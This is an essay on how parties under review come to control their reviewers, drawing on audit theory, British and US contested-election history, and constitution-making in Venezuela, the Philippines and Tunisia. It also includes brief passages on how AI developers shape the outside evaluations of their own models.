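# How those under review come to control the review: elections, constitution-making and the oversight of AI developers

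## What a review consists of and how it can be captured

A review is any procedure in which somebody, the reviewer, checks conduct or a result and issues a verdict on it. Financial audits, court challenges to an election, observer missions and safety tests of AI models are all reviews. The reviewed party is the person, group or company under examination. A review is captured when the reviewed party controls or influences it in a way that makes the verdict more favourable than the evidence warrants. Lawyers and accountants have long worried about capture, and the same worry now applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

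Suppose a government drafts a new constitution and puts it to a referendum. Its interior ministry runs the polling stations, counts the ballots and announces that 94 per cent of voters said yes. The ministry also holds the only records of the count at each station, and no law obliges it to show them to anyone. The announced figure may be correct, but the ministry could have announced the same figure if the true share had been 45 per cent, and nobody outside the ministry could have detected it.

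That government holds every part of the review. Most reviewed parties hold less, so it matters which parts they hold. There are five:

1. Somebody sets the question, which fixes the scope of the review. A reviewed party in control of the scope keeps the awkward matters out of it: a court may hear complaints about single polling stations, say, but not about whether the national total matches the station records.
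2. Somebody chooses the reviewer. The reviewed party can pick an ally, or a person whose next job depends on it, or an honest person who lacks the skill to find much.
3. The reviewer gathers evidence. Where the reviewed party controls access, the reviewer gets summaries in place of records, or a selection of files that somebody else made.
4. Somebody publishes a report. The reviewed party may hold it back until the decision has passed, cut passages out of it, or release one flattering sentence and keep the rest.
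5. Somebody acts on the report. A government that controls this part can thank its critics, print their findings in full and carry on as before.

### Why one captured part is enough

Accountants have a definition that covers two of these parts. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher quality with greater assurance that the company's financial reporting is good. That describes what the reader of the accounts hopes to get, whereas DeAngelo's version describes how the reader might fail to get it. As a formula:

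$$\Pr(\text{discover and report}) = \Pr(\text{discover}) \times \Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{discover})$$

The bar means "given that". An auditor scores zero if it finds no breaches or reports none of those it finds. These two abilities are easy to confuse. DeAngelo argued that big audit firms do better work because a firm with many clients has more to lose if it is caught shielding one of them. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that the connection between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of discovering a breach was very vague. Fear of disgrace may well make an auditor report what it has found, but it is less clear why it should make the auditor better at finding breaches.

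The same reasoning extends to all five parts. Suppose that a real fault exists. Let Q stand for the event that the question covers the fault, R for the event that the chosen reviewer has the skill and the will to pursue it, and E for the event that the evidence within reach reveals it. Let P mean that the published report states the fault, and A that somebody with the power to correct it does so. Then:

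$$\Pr(\text{corrected}) = \Pr(Q)\,\Pr(R \mid Q)\,\Pr(E \mid Q,R)\,\Pr(P \mid Q,R,E)\,\Pr(A \mid Q,R,E,P)$$

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, so nobody has to assume that the parts are independent. (They usually aren't. A ministry that picks the reviewer tends to have a say in what the reviewer sees.)

If each of the five factors is 0.9, their product is about 0.59, so even a rather good review leaves about two in five real faults uncorrected. If any one factor falls to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.9, the product drops to about 0.07, whichever part has failed. Perfecting the other four would raise it only to 0.1, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. A government can therefore control a review by controlling one of its five parts, while being generous with the other four and even advertising its generosity.

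These numbers are invented, and I know of no measurement of all five factors for a real referendum or a real AI evaluation.

The same arithmetic shows how much a favourable report should reassure a reader. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault, and the reviewer never reports a fault that isn't there. Only the first four parts of the review affect what the report states. If all four are at 0.9, a favourable report should lower the reader's estimate to about 13 per cent. If one of them is at 0.1 instead, the estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent.

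However, the product covers only one route to correction. If an independent review has a 0.59 chance of success and a captured one has a 0.07 chance, the chance that at least one works is about 0.62, nearly all of which comes from the independent review.

### What a charge of capture needs

A review can be weak without being captured. An observer mission that can afford to visit only fifty of ten thousand polling stations will miss a good deal of fraud, but this is an honest error if the government did nothing to keep the mission small.

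Capture includes more than bribery. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) lists implicit bribes as one of several mechanisms. Regulators may also give in to threats of political or legal retaliation, or may spend so long around an industry that they adopt its way of thinking, perhaps without noticing. A government whose own statute lets it appoint its reviewer can capture the review without paying anyone or breaking any law.

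Regulatory capture is a wider idea than the capture of a review. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The benefits he had in mind were subsidies, price-fixing, curbs on substitute products and, above all, barriers against new rivals. He pointed out, for example, that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Stigler's industries want a favourable rule, whereas a party under review wants a favourable verdict. What Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get existing rules weakened or left unenforced, is closer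 to the capture of a review. Even so, an AI company that lobbies successfully for a lenient safety law may have captured regulation without influencing any review.

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily, and they set a demanding standard of proof. The accuser should offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, and show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. For a review, this means saying what verdict the evidence warranted, showing that the actual verdict was more favourable to the reviewed party, and showing what that party did to bring this about.

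A favourable verdict does not by itself prove capture. The reviewed party may have behaved well, in which case an incorruptible reviewer would have reached the same conclusion. Evidence of motive is not enough either, since nearly every reviewed party wants to pass. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a letter from 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and later US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

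I think this standard is right for accusations but awkward for reviews, because the most completely captured review leaves no evidence of what the verdict should have been.

In the referendum above, no one can show that the count was false because the ministry holds the station records. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real cases, and regard over-diagnosis as the more common mistake. A critic needs the full proof to say that the ministry falsified the result, but can still say that the announced result is poor evidence of how people voted by showing only who held the records.

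Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still does the public net good despite the industry's influence, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. A weakly captured review may still catch some faults, but a strongly captured one can do harm if its verdict wrongly reassures people and they become less careful.

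### Judging one's own case

The traditional remedy is the maxim that no one should be judge in their own case (*nemo iudex in sua causa*). Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traces it to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian and, in English law, to Bonham's Case of 1610. In that case, the London college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected that this made the college's officers both judges and parties. James Madison later extended the maxim to legislatures, in which a majority votes on laws that favour its own interests.

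The difficulty is that somebody has to judge the judge. When Virginia's courts disputed the US Supreme Court's power to overrule them in 1816, Justice Joseph Story replied that the final authority to decide must rest somewhere, and that somebody can abuse it wherever it rests. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued more generally that, unless appeals go on forever, some person or institution will always rule on whether its own view is acceptable. Courts accept this under the rule of necessity, which *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) sums up as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". The rule allows judges to hear a case in which virtually every available judge has the same disqualifying interest, as when US federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' pay.

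Formal independence may not last. Arizona assigned an independent commission to draw its electoral districts, but in 2011 the governor and the state senate removed the commission's chair, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party. Vermeule concludes that it is never enough to object that an institution judges its own case. One must also ask whether any impartial alternative exists, and whether using it would mean spending too much money or losing too much expertise, independence or energy.

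That is a fair criticism of the maxim as a universal rule, but it weakens the case for outside review less than it might seem to. Story and Waldron were writing about the authority to decide, which has to end with someone, but other people can still have the information they need to check the decision. An electoral commission can have the final say on who won and still give a copy of every station's tally sheet, the signed record of its count, to anyone who asks. Checking the reviewers doesn't require an endless series of inspectors either, since a second team can repeat a random sample of the checks, or someone can plant known faults and see whether the reviewer finds them.

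### Who reviews AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of their own review. Their staff test a model before release, and executives or a board may then decide whether the results are good enough. Outside review comes from third-party evaluators, which test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, and from government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

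AI developers can influence even outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When developers do grant deeper access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Of the five parts of a review, the developer can therefore influence the question, the evidence and the report, and it has generally chosen the evaluator too. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the terms at first hand but also have an interest in a larger market for audits.

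Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government, which may itself be a customer of the companies under review.

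## Legislatures that judged their own elections

From the reign of Elizabeth I until 1868, the House of Commons claimed the right to decide who had won its disputed seats. The US House of Representatives still has that right. The majority party in such a chamber reviews results on which its power depends. Both houses kept records of their disputes, so historians can count how often the majority ruled in its own favour, but it is harder to tell how often those rulings were correct.

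### Walpole and the Chippenham petition

A defeated candidate in eighteenth-century Britain could petition the Commons to overturn the result. According to *Controverted Elections*, a guide from ECPPEC, a research project on the period's elections, the House heard some petitions itself and sent most to its Committee of Privileges and Elections, which was in effect the whole House. The committee was supposed to decide each petition on its merits, but the largest party used it to unseat opponents and bring in its own supporters. The House never heard 70 per cent of the petitions that opposition candidates brought between 1715 and 1754. A count of biased verdicts would leave these petitions out because they never reached a verdict.

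Sir Robert Walpole, the prime minister for much of this period, relied on the system but could not always get his way. *‘Manifest injustice and glaring violation of all truth’* (Littleton, 2020) describes Walpole's vendetta against Lord Bruce, an opposition organiser. Walpole swore that no member whom Bruce had recommended would keep his seat. At Marlborough in 1734 only 22 men had the vote, and 14 of them chose Bruce's candidates, but the government's losing candidates petitioned anyway. Bruce drew up lists of more than 500 MPs and sent friends to lobby those who needed persuading. The government's majority on the case fell from 45 in February 1735 to four in late March, and the next day the House rejected the petition. The petition also failed because the court of King's Bench had already ruled on one of the central charges, and lawyers in the Commons refused to help a party vote overturn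 a judicial ruling.

Walpole lost office over an election petition. After the election of 1741, his side challenged an opposition victory at Chippenham. The opposition had by then won the chairmanship of the elections committee. On 28 January 1742 the government lost a preliminary vote on Chippenham by one, and five days later it lost another by sixteen. According to Littleton, Walpole treated this as a vote of no confidence, took a peerage on 6 February and resigned on 11 February.

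Those two votes showed how many members would still support Walpole, not who had won Chippenham. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Conservative MP Lord Mahon said in February 1839 that members in Walpole's day had asked only whether an election result helped or hurt their own party.

### Choosing judges by lot

In 1770 George Grenville, a former prime minister, complained that the members who would judge an election petition were often managing the case for one of the candidates, so that the House saw "justice sacrificed to numbers". *Before and after the Grenville Act* (Fewster, 2016) uses a 1768 petition from Morpeth to illustrate the influence of ministers and other powerful people over such cases. Grenville's Act took petitions away from the whole House and gave each one to a small committee chosen partly by lot.

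Irish and colonial legislatures copied the scheme. Under Upper Canada's Act of 1824 (reproduced in BNALD, a database of British North American statutes), the clerk shook up slips bearing members' names in three boxes or glasses. He drew from each in turn and handed the slips to the Speaker, who read them out. The House set aside anyone who had voted in the disputed election or had a petition of his own pending, and excused members aged sixty or over. The two sides then struck off names. In an Irish version that the Ulster Historical Foundation summarises, they took turns until 15 of the 35 names remained, and the committee's decision was final.

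At Westminster the strikes left thirteen members, and each side could then add a nominee, which made fifteen. The nominees were open partisans, although in one case in Hansard the petitioner gave up his right to name one and the thirteen members chose that nominee instead. By 1839 the clerk was drawing 33 names, each side struck eleven, and the remaining eleven formed the committee.

Some arithmetic shows how much partiality this left. Suppose that all 33 members drawn are firm partisans and that each side strikes eleven opponents. A side with *m* of the 33 names then ends up with

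$$m - 11$$

of the eleven places, for any *m* from 11 to 22. If the draw gives the government 17 names and the opposition 16, the committee splits six to five. A draw of 18 to 15 gives seven to four, and a draw of 22 to 11 gives the government every place. So the strikes could not change which side had the majority, and they usually made it more lopsided. Mahon said that his own election had once gone before a committee of eleven political opponents.

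The lottery did more good than the strikes. A government with 55 per cent of the members could win every case in a vote of the whole House. Under the lottery, it would have a majority on a little over 70 per cent of committees if everybody attended and nobody was neutral. That was fairer to the opposition as a party, but a candidate could still lose because he drew an unfavourable committee. Mahon cited two petitions against Daniel O'Connell's election for Dublin that raised the same question about which voters qualified. One committee unseated O'Connell, and the next let him keep his seat.

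The scheme worked better when some members had no firm party. If the draw yielded 14 government supporters, 13 opponents and six independents, the strikes would leave three supporters, two opponents and all six independents, who would decide the case. Mahon thought this was why the Act had satisfied nearly everyone for decades. Before the Reform Act of 1832, perhaps 150 members sat for small boroughs and owed little to either party. In 1839 he doubted that anyone could name more than five independents in a House of 658. With so few, a draw of 33 would include any of them less than a quarter of the time. But Mahon was relying on what older members had told him, and Ralph Bernal, a member for nearly eighteen years, remembered similar complaints from well before 1832.

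Striking also made the committees less competent. Mahon joked that it had become a science whose first rule was to keep any member who was old and infirm. The parties also liked to keep very young members, especially those who had never studied law. A committee could therefore be balanced between the parties and still not understand the case.

### Why petitions went to the judges

The debates suggest that continued party-line voting in its committees was not why the Commons gave up its petitions in 1868. Parliament had replaced the lottery years earlier, and since 1848 six members appointed by the Speaker had picked a committee of four and a chairman for each case. Hansard reports that Sir Stafford Northcote, who spoke for the transfer to judges, agreed that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to name a case in which these newer committees had failed in their duty.

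The complaints were now about bribery that the committees never uncovered. Introducing the bill, Benjamin Disraeli told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the existing trials were expensive, uncertain in outcome and powerless against "corrupt compromise", in which the parties withdrew petitions to hide worse conduct than any that came to trial. Samuel Whitbread, who had sat on the committee that proposed using judges, said that the two sides paired off petitions against each other so that the worst cases never came out, though he admitted that evidence of this was hard to get. He also said that witnesses at Westminster repeatedly gave answers that everyone present knew were untrue. He thought they would find it harder to lie in their own town, in front of people who knew the facts. A judge could go there without waiting for Parliament to meet.

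The judges told the government that the plan was objectionable on constitutional grounds and that they could not combine the work with their other duties. Disraeli then proposed instead a new court of three members, each paid £2,000 a year, but many MPs thought a makeshift court unworthy of the task, and Parliament eventually gave election petitions to judges from the existing superior courts. Hansard records Sir George Bowyer's objection that a single judge was far worse than a committee of five. The Act still passed in July 1868. Hansard's *Norwich Election* records that one of the judges, Sir Samuel Martin, soon reported to the Commons that corrupt practices had prevailed at Norwich.

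### What self-judgment was meant to protect

Alexander Mitchell, who led the resistance in the debate with Whitbread and Northcote, argued that the bill would place the power of the Crown between the voters and the House. History supported his concern. Elizabeth I and James I had tried to decide who held seats in the Commons, and Charles I entered the chamber in person to seize five members. A 1704 resolution, printed in *Proceedings in Parliament (1695-1745)*, declared that the Commons had the sole right to determine the elections of its own members, unless an Act of Parliament said otherwise. Nearly every colonial legislature in America adopted similar protection out of the same fear of executive power, and the framers of the US Constitution followed them.

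In 1839, replying to Mahon's proposal for three election judges with life tenure, Sir Robert Peel had also raised the practical problem that somebody would have to tell a failing judge when to retire. If a majority of the Commons did so, party politics would return, and Peel assumed that the House would never let the Crown do it.

Mahon answered that the danger from the Crown had passed, so there was no reason to keep defending against it. Whitbread pointed out that the House of Commons had already given up the power it was anxious about losing, since it could not overrule its own election committees. Northcote said that the whole country, not just the House, had an interest in honest elections. His reply applies equally to AI developers that grade themselves.

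Of these answers, Mahon's matters most for other countries, because it holds only where the executive cannot pressure the courts. If a president can appoint and dismiss judges at will, moving election disputes to the courts replaces one interested reviewer with another, probably more dangerous one. But the argument from independence justifies only keeping the executive out, and a legislature can do that without letting its majority decide. Mahon wanted three members from each side to choose the election judges. If they could not agree, one side would propose three names and the other would pick one, and the two sides would swap roles for the next vacancy.

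### 601 contests in the US House

The American House kept the power to judge its own election disputes. Jenkins, in *Partisanship and Contested Election Cases in the House of Representatives, 1789-2002*, found 601 cases and recorded the parties involved, what the committee recommended and what the House did. The certified winner kept the seat in 67.7 per cent of cases, the challenger took it in 21.3 per cent, and the House declared it vacant in the remaining 11 per cent.

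The majority party won most of the disputes that were probably serious. Across all cases in which one of its candidates was involved and the House awarded the seat, that candidate won only 50.2 per cent of the time. But majority-party candidates brought 72 per cent of the challenges, and Jenkins suspected that many of these were frivolous attempts to profit from having friends in the House. He therefore tried two ways of isolating the serious cases. The majority party won nearly 70 per cent of the cases that split the committee. It also gained the seat in 91 (85.8 per cent) of the 106 cases where the House replaced the certified winner with the challenger.

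The right baseline for that last figure is about 72 per cent rather than an even split. Majority-party candidates brought more of the challenges, so they would have won about that share of those seats if every challenge had had the same chance of success. On these numbers, a challenger from the majority party was somewhat more than twice as likely to succeed as one from the minority. If Jenkins is right that the majority's challenges were weaker on average, the favouritism was greater than that ratio suggests.

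Members' votes were similarly partisan. In 87 per cent of the recorded votes on contested elections, at least half of one major party opposed at least half of the other. The proportion was still about 80 per cent after 1899, although by then the House was taking recorded votes in only about one case in seven.

To measure how much the majority gained, Jenkins compared each actual House with the one that would have sat if every certified winner had kept the seat. The difference was usually tiny. The majority party gained five seats in total between 1789 and 1865, and ten in the 49 Congresses from 1905 on, never more than one at a time. Gains were larger in the late nineteenth century. In the Congress of 1869–71, contests added ten seats to the Republican majority, enlarging it by 6.2 per cent. Republicans gained another five seats in 1881–83, eight in 1889–91 and nine in 1895–97.

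In the Congress of 1931–33, the House decided a contest for an Illinois seat in which the Republican Peter Granata had beaten the Democrat Stanley Kunz by 1,171 votes. A Democratic election board recounted the ballots and announced that Kunz had won by 1,288. The Democrats on the House committee accepted the recount, and the House seated Kunz, which gave his party a bare majority. The committee never received the disputed ballots or any of the testimony. Its majority relied on second-hand accounts from its own allies, which is a better reason to distrust the decision than party alignment alone.

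### When an interested judge may be right

Most of the seats that Republicans gained after 1877 were in the South, where white Democrats were using fraud, intimidation and violence to keep Black citizens, who mostly supported the Republicans, from voting. Once federal troops had withdrawn, the House's power over its own elections was the main remedy left, so the late nineteenth-century figures are not simply a record of stolen seats. In the five Congresses that Republicans controlled between 1881 and 1901, they held 58 seats from the former Confederate states, 20 of them as a result of contests. The men the House seated included Robert Smalls and George W. Murray of South Carolina and John M. Langston of Virginia, all of them Black.

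The timing offers a partial test of whether Republicans were responding to fraud or to their own needs. Between 1871 and 1875, when the army was supervising Southern elections, a Republican House gave five Southern seats to Democratic challengers and two to Republican ones. After the troops left, a Republican House seated 20 Southern Republicans and no Southern Democrats. An impartial court might also have ruled mostly for Republicans in those later years, because Democrats committed most of the wrongdoing.

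The end of the practice fits self-interest better than concern for Black voters. By 1900 Republicans were strong enough elsewhere to control the House without the South, and in the next five Congresses, all of them Republican, they did not unseat any Southern Democrat in favour of a Republican. Broadstreet's *Disputed Elections in the U.S. House*, which updates Jenkins's count to 613 cases, describes how Southern states had by then started to disenfranchise Black voters by law. That may explain some of the change, since a candidate can challenge a fraudulent count more easily than a state law that keeps his supporters from voting. But a party that mainly wanted to defend Black voters would still have had good reason to keep trying.

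The House probably acted both to correct fraud and to favour its own party, and historians cannot separate these motives by counting outcomes. William F. Aldrich of Alabama lost three elections in a row on the official count, and a Republican House gave him the seat each time. The results would look the same whether local officials had cheated him each time or the House had favoured him. To tell which, a historian would have to read the testimony in each case and judge what verdict it supported.

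Even where the House was right, it corrected very little. After the next election, Republicans held only eight of the 20 seats, five of them only after contesting the result again. The House could replace the member, but the same local officials usually ran the next election.

### France, and six votes in Iowa

French deputies judged their own elections too. In 1839 Mahon told the Commons that the French chamber was divided into general committees, one of which tried each petition, and he thought this even worse than the British system. Deputies kept this power for more than another century. In 1956 members of the National Assembly judged and unseated several of their rivals, deputies from Pierre Poujade's new anti-tax movement. Two years later, Article 59 of the constitution of the Fifth Republic gave a new Constitutional Council the power to decide disputed parliamentary elections.

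The United States has kept the old rule. Article I of the Constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its members' elections, and in *Roudebush v. Hartke* (1972) the Supreme Court confirmed that the chamber makes the final decision. An Act of 1969 updated the procedure for taking testimony and recounting ballots. Some scholars think it also made challengers prove more, and the House has dismissed most cases since. Jenkins counted five successful challengers in 128 cases between 1921 and 2002. According to Broadstreet, a contest last changed who held a seat in 1985, when a Democratic majority seated Frank McCloskey of Indiana in place of Richard McIntyre, the Republican the state had certified. Republicans walked out in protest.

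In 2020 Iowa certified Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican, as the winner of a U.S. House seat by six votes. Rita Hart, her Democratic opponent, said officials had left out 22 ballots legally cast for her, enough to make her the winner by 16. Hart took the dispute straight to the House instead of the courts. Democrats held 221 seats there to the Republicans' 211. Before the Democrats had looked at a single ballot, the senior Republican on the committee in charge suggested that they might try to steal the seat. Hart withdrew her challenge at the end of March 2021, and the House never ruled on the 22 ballots.

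## Who appoints the bodies that approve elections and constitutions

Most democracies have taken election disputes away from their legislatures. A commission runs the vote and a court hears complaints, and one or both may also have to approve a new constitution. But governments with a stake in these decisions often appoint the commissioners and judges.

Appointment is only the most visible lever. A government that inherits an independent commissioner may be able to remove her, and the threat alone can be enough. Removal often matters more than appointment, because a commissioner with a secure term can afford to be ungrateful, while one whom the government can dismiss has to go on pleasing it. A finance ministry can release a commission's budget too late for it to train staff or check the voters' roll. A president can leave seats on it empty. A government that dislikes where a review is heading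 can also replace the reviewer halfway through, or hand the decision to a body it has just invented. (A company board that appoints its own safety committee has most of these levers too.)

### Drafters with something to gain

The people who write a constitution decide which offices will exist and how strong each will be, and many of them hope to hold those offices. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, sorted their interests into personal, group and institutional ones. Czech deputies pursued a personal interest in 1992 when they gave themselves immunity from all prosecution unless parliament consented, which in effect freed them from traffic penalties. Parties pursue group interests when they choose voting systems. Large parties tend to want single-member districts, and small ones proportional representation. A body pursues an institutional interest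 when it helps to write the constitution and gives itself an important role in it.

Elster conjectured that institutional interest had mattered most in Eastern Europe after 1989, where every constituent assembly was also the ordinary legislature. If he was right, these assemblies should have favoured parliament over the president and the courts, kept the same number of chambers, and kept the power to amend the constitution for themselves. Mostly they did. Presidents were weak everywhere except Poland, where the presidency came out of earlier talks between the communist government and the opposition. Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria kept one chamber, and Poland and Romania kept two. Only Romania made a referendum compulsory for amendments. But most of these assemblies also created strong constitutional courts, which a self-interested legislature should not have wanted, and half a dozen countries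 leaving the same kind of regime at the same time are a small sample.

The reasons drafters give for a clause are poor evidence of their motives. Elster observed that large parties defend their favourite voting system on grounds of stable government, and small parties defend theirs on grounds of fair representation. He therefore proposed that a specially convened assembly write the constitution and that the ordinary legislature have no central part in ratifying it. More tentatively, he suggested electing the assembly by proportional representation and delaying the date on which the constitution takes effect, so that drafters would find it harder to write rules for their own immediate advantage. He admitted that countries can rarely wait, since they usually write constitutions in a crisis.

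### A people bound by nothing earlier

Elster's advice assumes that somebody can set rules for a constituent assembly and make it follow them. Under the doctrine of constituent power, nobody has the right to do this. The classic source of the doctrine is *What Is the Third Estate?*, a 1789 pamphlet by the French clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès. Sieyès separated the constituent power, which makes a constitution, from the constituted powers, such as parliaments and courts, which exist under one. He argued that constituted powers cannot change the terms of their own authority, that only the nation can do so, and that no earlier law binds the nation.

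Sieyès and Elster agree that officeholders should not redesign their own offices, but they disagree about what may restrain the people who do the redesigning. In 1928 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, took the doctrine of constituent power further, arguing that the people's power to make a constitution survives its adoption and stays above it. In *Hannah Arendt in Venezuela*, Braver (2016) points out that supporters and critics of popular constitution-making tend to picture the people as Schmitt did, outside and above all law.

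American history gives the doctrine some support. Congress told the Philadelphia convention of 1787 to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution, sent it to state conventions rather than state legislatures, and decided that nine states were enough to ratify it, although their instructions required every state. Elster thinks this was to be expected, because a country calls an assembly when the old regime has failed, so the assembly has little reason to obey it. He later added that, in practice, constituent assemblies believe they are all-powerful once they exist.

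However, a people can express its will only through some procedure, and somebody has to design it, run it and announce the result. If no existing institution may check those steps, the assembly judges its own claim to speak for the people.

### Venezuela, 1999

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had helped lead a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 after promising a constituent assembly. The 1961 constitution did not provide for one and could be revised only with the consent of both houses of Congress, which his opponents controlled.

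The most detailed account is by the lawyer Allan Brewer-Carías, who sat in the assembly, dissented from many of its decisions and campaigned against the finished text. His judgements are an opponent's, but he gives each ruling and its date. According to Brewer-Carías, in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process as an Instrument for Framing the Development*, citizens asked the Supreme Court whether the constitution had to be amended before an assembly could be called. On 19 January 1999, under public pressure from Chávez, the court replied that voters could be consulted about an assembly in a referendum, but it did not say whether an amendment was needed. Chávez ordered the referendum on his first day in office. He wanted voters to let him alone decide the assembly's composition, procedure, mission and duration.

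The court then tried to limit what it had allowed. It ruled that voters themselves had to approve the assembly's terms, and that the assembly would have no "original" constituent power, so the 1961 constitution would still bind it. The referendum went ahead on 25 April. About 38 per cent of the electorate took part, and 82 per cent of them voted yes.

The voting system for the assembly greatly helped Chávez. In each state, voters had as many votes as there were seats, so a disciplined majority could win every seat. Another 24 members came from a single national constituency, where each voter could choose ten names. Chávez ran only 20 candidates there, in two lists of ten, one for the east of the country and one for the west. His candidates won 65.8 per cent of all votes cast. If his share in the national constituency was similar and split evenly between the lists, about a third of voters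 supported each of the 20. The opposition could have taken ten seats by uniting the remaining third behind ten names, but it won four. Of the assembly's 131 seats, Chávez's candidates took 123, three went to indigenous representatives who also supported him, and five went to opponents.

In August the assembly declared that it held original constituent power, which the Supreme Court had denied it in the spring, and that it could limit or abolish any organ of the state. It set up a commission to intervene in the judiciary, dissolved Congress and the state legislatures, and suspended municipal elections. Opponents challenged these acts in the same court. The judges upheld them on 14 October, and one judge joined the commission. The assembly still dismissed nearly all of the judges two months later.

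Voters approved the constitution on 15 December, with 71.8 per cent in favour on a turnout of about 44 per cent. It gave Chávez a longer term and the right to stand for immediate re-election. It also required committees including representatives of civil society to nominate senior judges and electoral officials. Within a week, the assembly bypassed that rule with a transitional decree that it never put to voters. It appointed a new supreme tribunal, a new chief prosecutor and a new electoral council, which later announced the disputed results of 2017 and 2024. When opponents challenged the decree, the tribunal it had created upheld it on the grounds that the assembly had stood above the constitution. The tribunal also held, in a preliminary ruling, that the constitution's qualifications for judges did not apply to its own members, because the legislature would be "ratifying" rather than appointing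 them.

I-CONnect's *The trouble with constituent power in Latin America* concludes that, in practice, Chávez first used the doctrine of constituent power to get around a hostile legislature in Venezuela, and the constituent assembly then used it to dominate every other institution. Braver draws a different lesson from the same events, following the philosopher Hannah Arendt in arguing that a people can act only by adapting existing institutions, sometimes in unconventional ways. On that view, Venezuela could have departed from its amendment procedure without placing the assembly above every other institution.

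The old reviewers were not impartial either. Party leaders in Congress had chosen the Supreme Court's judges, and support for the two main parties had fallen from 93 per cent in 1988 to 11 per cent in December 1998. Chávez was popular and might well have won an honest referendum whichever judges oversaw it. The capture mattered mainly later, when no court or commission could still refuse him.

Venezuela also shows a weakness in Elster's main recommendation. As he advised, the assembly was specially convened and separate from the ordinary legislature, but its members were loyal to a president who stood to benefit. Elster's more tentative advice on proportional representation would have helped more. Chávez had two-thirds of the votes, so he would still have had a large majority under that system, but the opposition would have had about 45 seats instead of five.

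### The Philippines, 1973

President Ferdinand Marcos had already placed the Philippines under martial law when an elected convention approved a new constitution on 30 November 1972. He called a plebiscite for 15 January 1973 and allowed open debate on the text for a few weeks. Opponents asked the Supreme Court to stop the vote. Marcos then ended the debate, postponed the plebiscite and put the constitution to "citizens' assemblies" in every village and city district.

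These assemblies were very different from a plebiscite. Anyone aged fifteen or over could take part, although the 1935 constitution had set the voting age at 21. People often voted by a show of hands, and one of the questions was whether they still wanted a plebiscite. The Commission on Elections, which supervised ordinary plebiscites, did not run the assemblies, and local officials reported the totals.

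On 17 January Marcos proclaimed that the assemblies had approved the constitution by 14,976,561 votes to 743,869, or 95 per cent. The Supreme Court was hearing the plebiscite cases that day when the justice secretary brought the Chief Justice a copy of the proclamation. Five days later, as Jur.ph's *Case Summary (G.R. No. L-36142)* records, the court dismissed most of those cases as moot because there was no longer a plebiscite to stop.

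New petitions asked the Philippine Supreme Court to rule that the constitution had not been validly ratified. The court decided them on 31 March 1973 in *Josue Javellana v. The Executive Secretary, et al*. The ten justices were more divided than Jur.ph's *Javellana vs. Executive Secretary* suggests, which summarises the case as a dismissal on the ground that ratification was a political question. Six justices found that the assemblies had not met the ratification rule in the 1935 constitution, which required a vote by qualified electors. Six also voted to dismiss the petitions. Two justices did both, because they thought that whether the constitution was now in effect depended on matters outside a court's competence. The judgment declared that no judicial obstacle remained to treating the constitution as in force.

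The ruling also affected the judges' own jobs, because the new constitution's transitional articles let sitting judges stay until the age of seventy unless the president replaced them sooner. Nobody can tell from the opinions whether this swayed any of the justices, and four did vote against Marcos. A majority found that a clear standard had been breached, but the court provided no remedy.

### Tunisia, 2022

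Marcos bypassed his electoral commission, whereas Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, kept the commission and changed its members. Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, began to legislate by decree, and then called a referendum on a new constitution for 25 July 2022. Under the existing law, parliament elected the commission's nine members, each by a two-thirds majority. In April, three months before the vote, Saied decreed a commission of seven and gave himself the power to appoint them all. He picked three directly from among members of earlier electoral bodies. Judicial councils nominated three judges, but Saied had replaced those councils in February. A state computing centre nominated the seventh member.

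The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, advised Tunisia in May to restore its old electoral commission. Saied replied that the panel's members were no longer welcome in the country. On 1 June he dismissed 57 judges.

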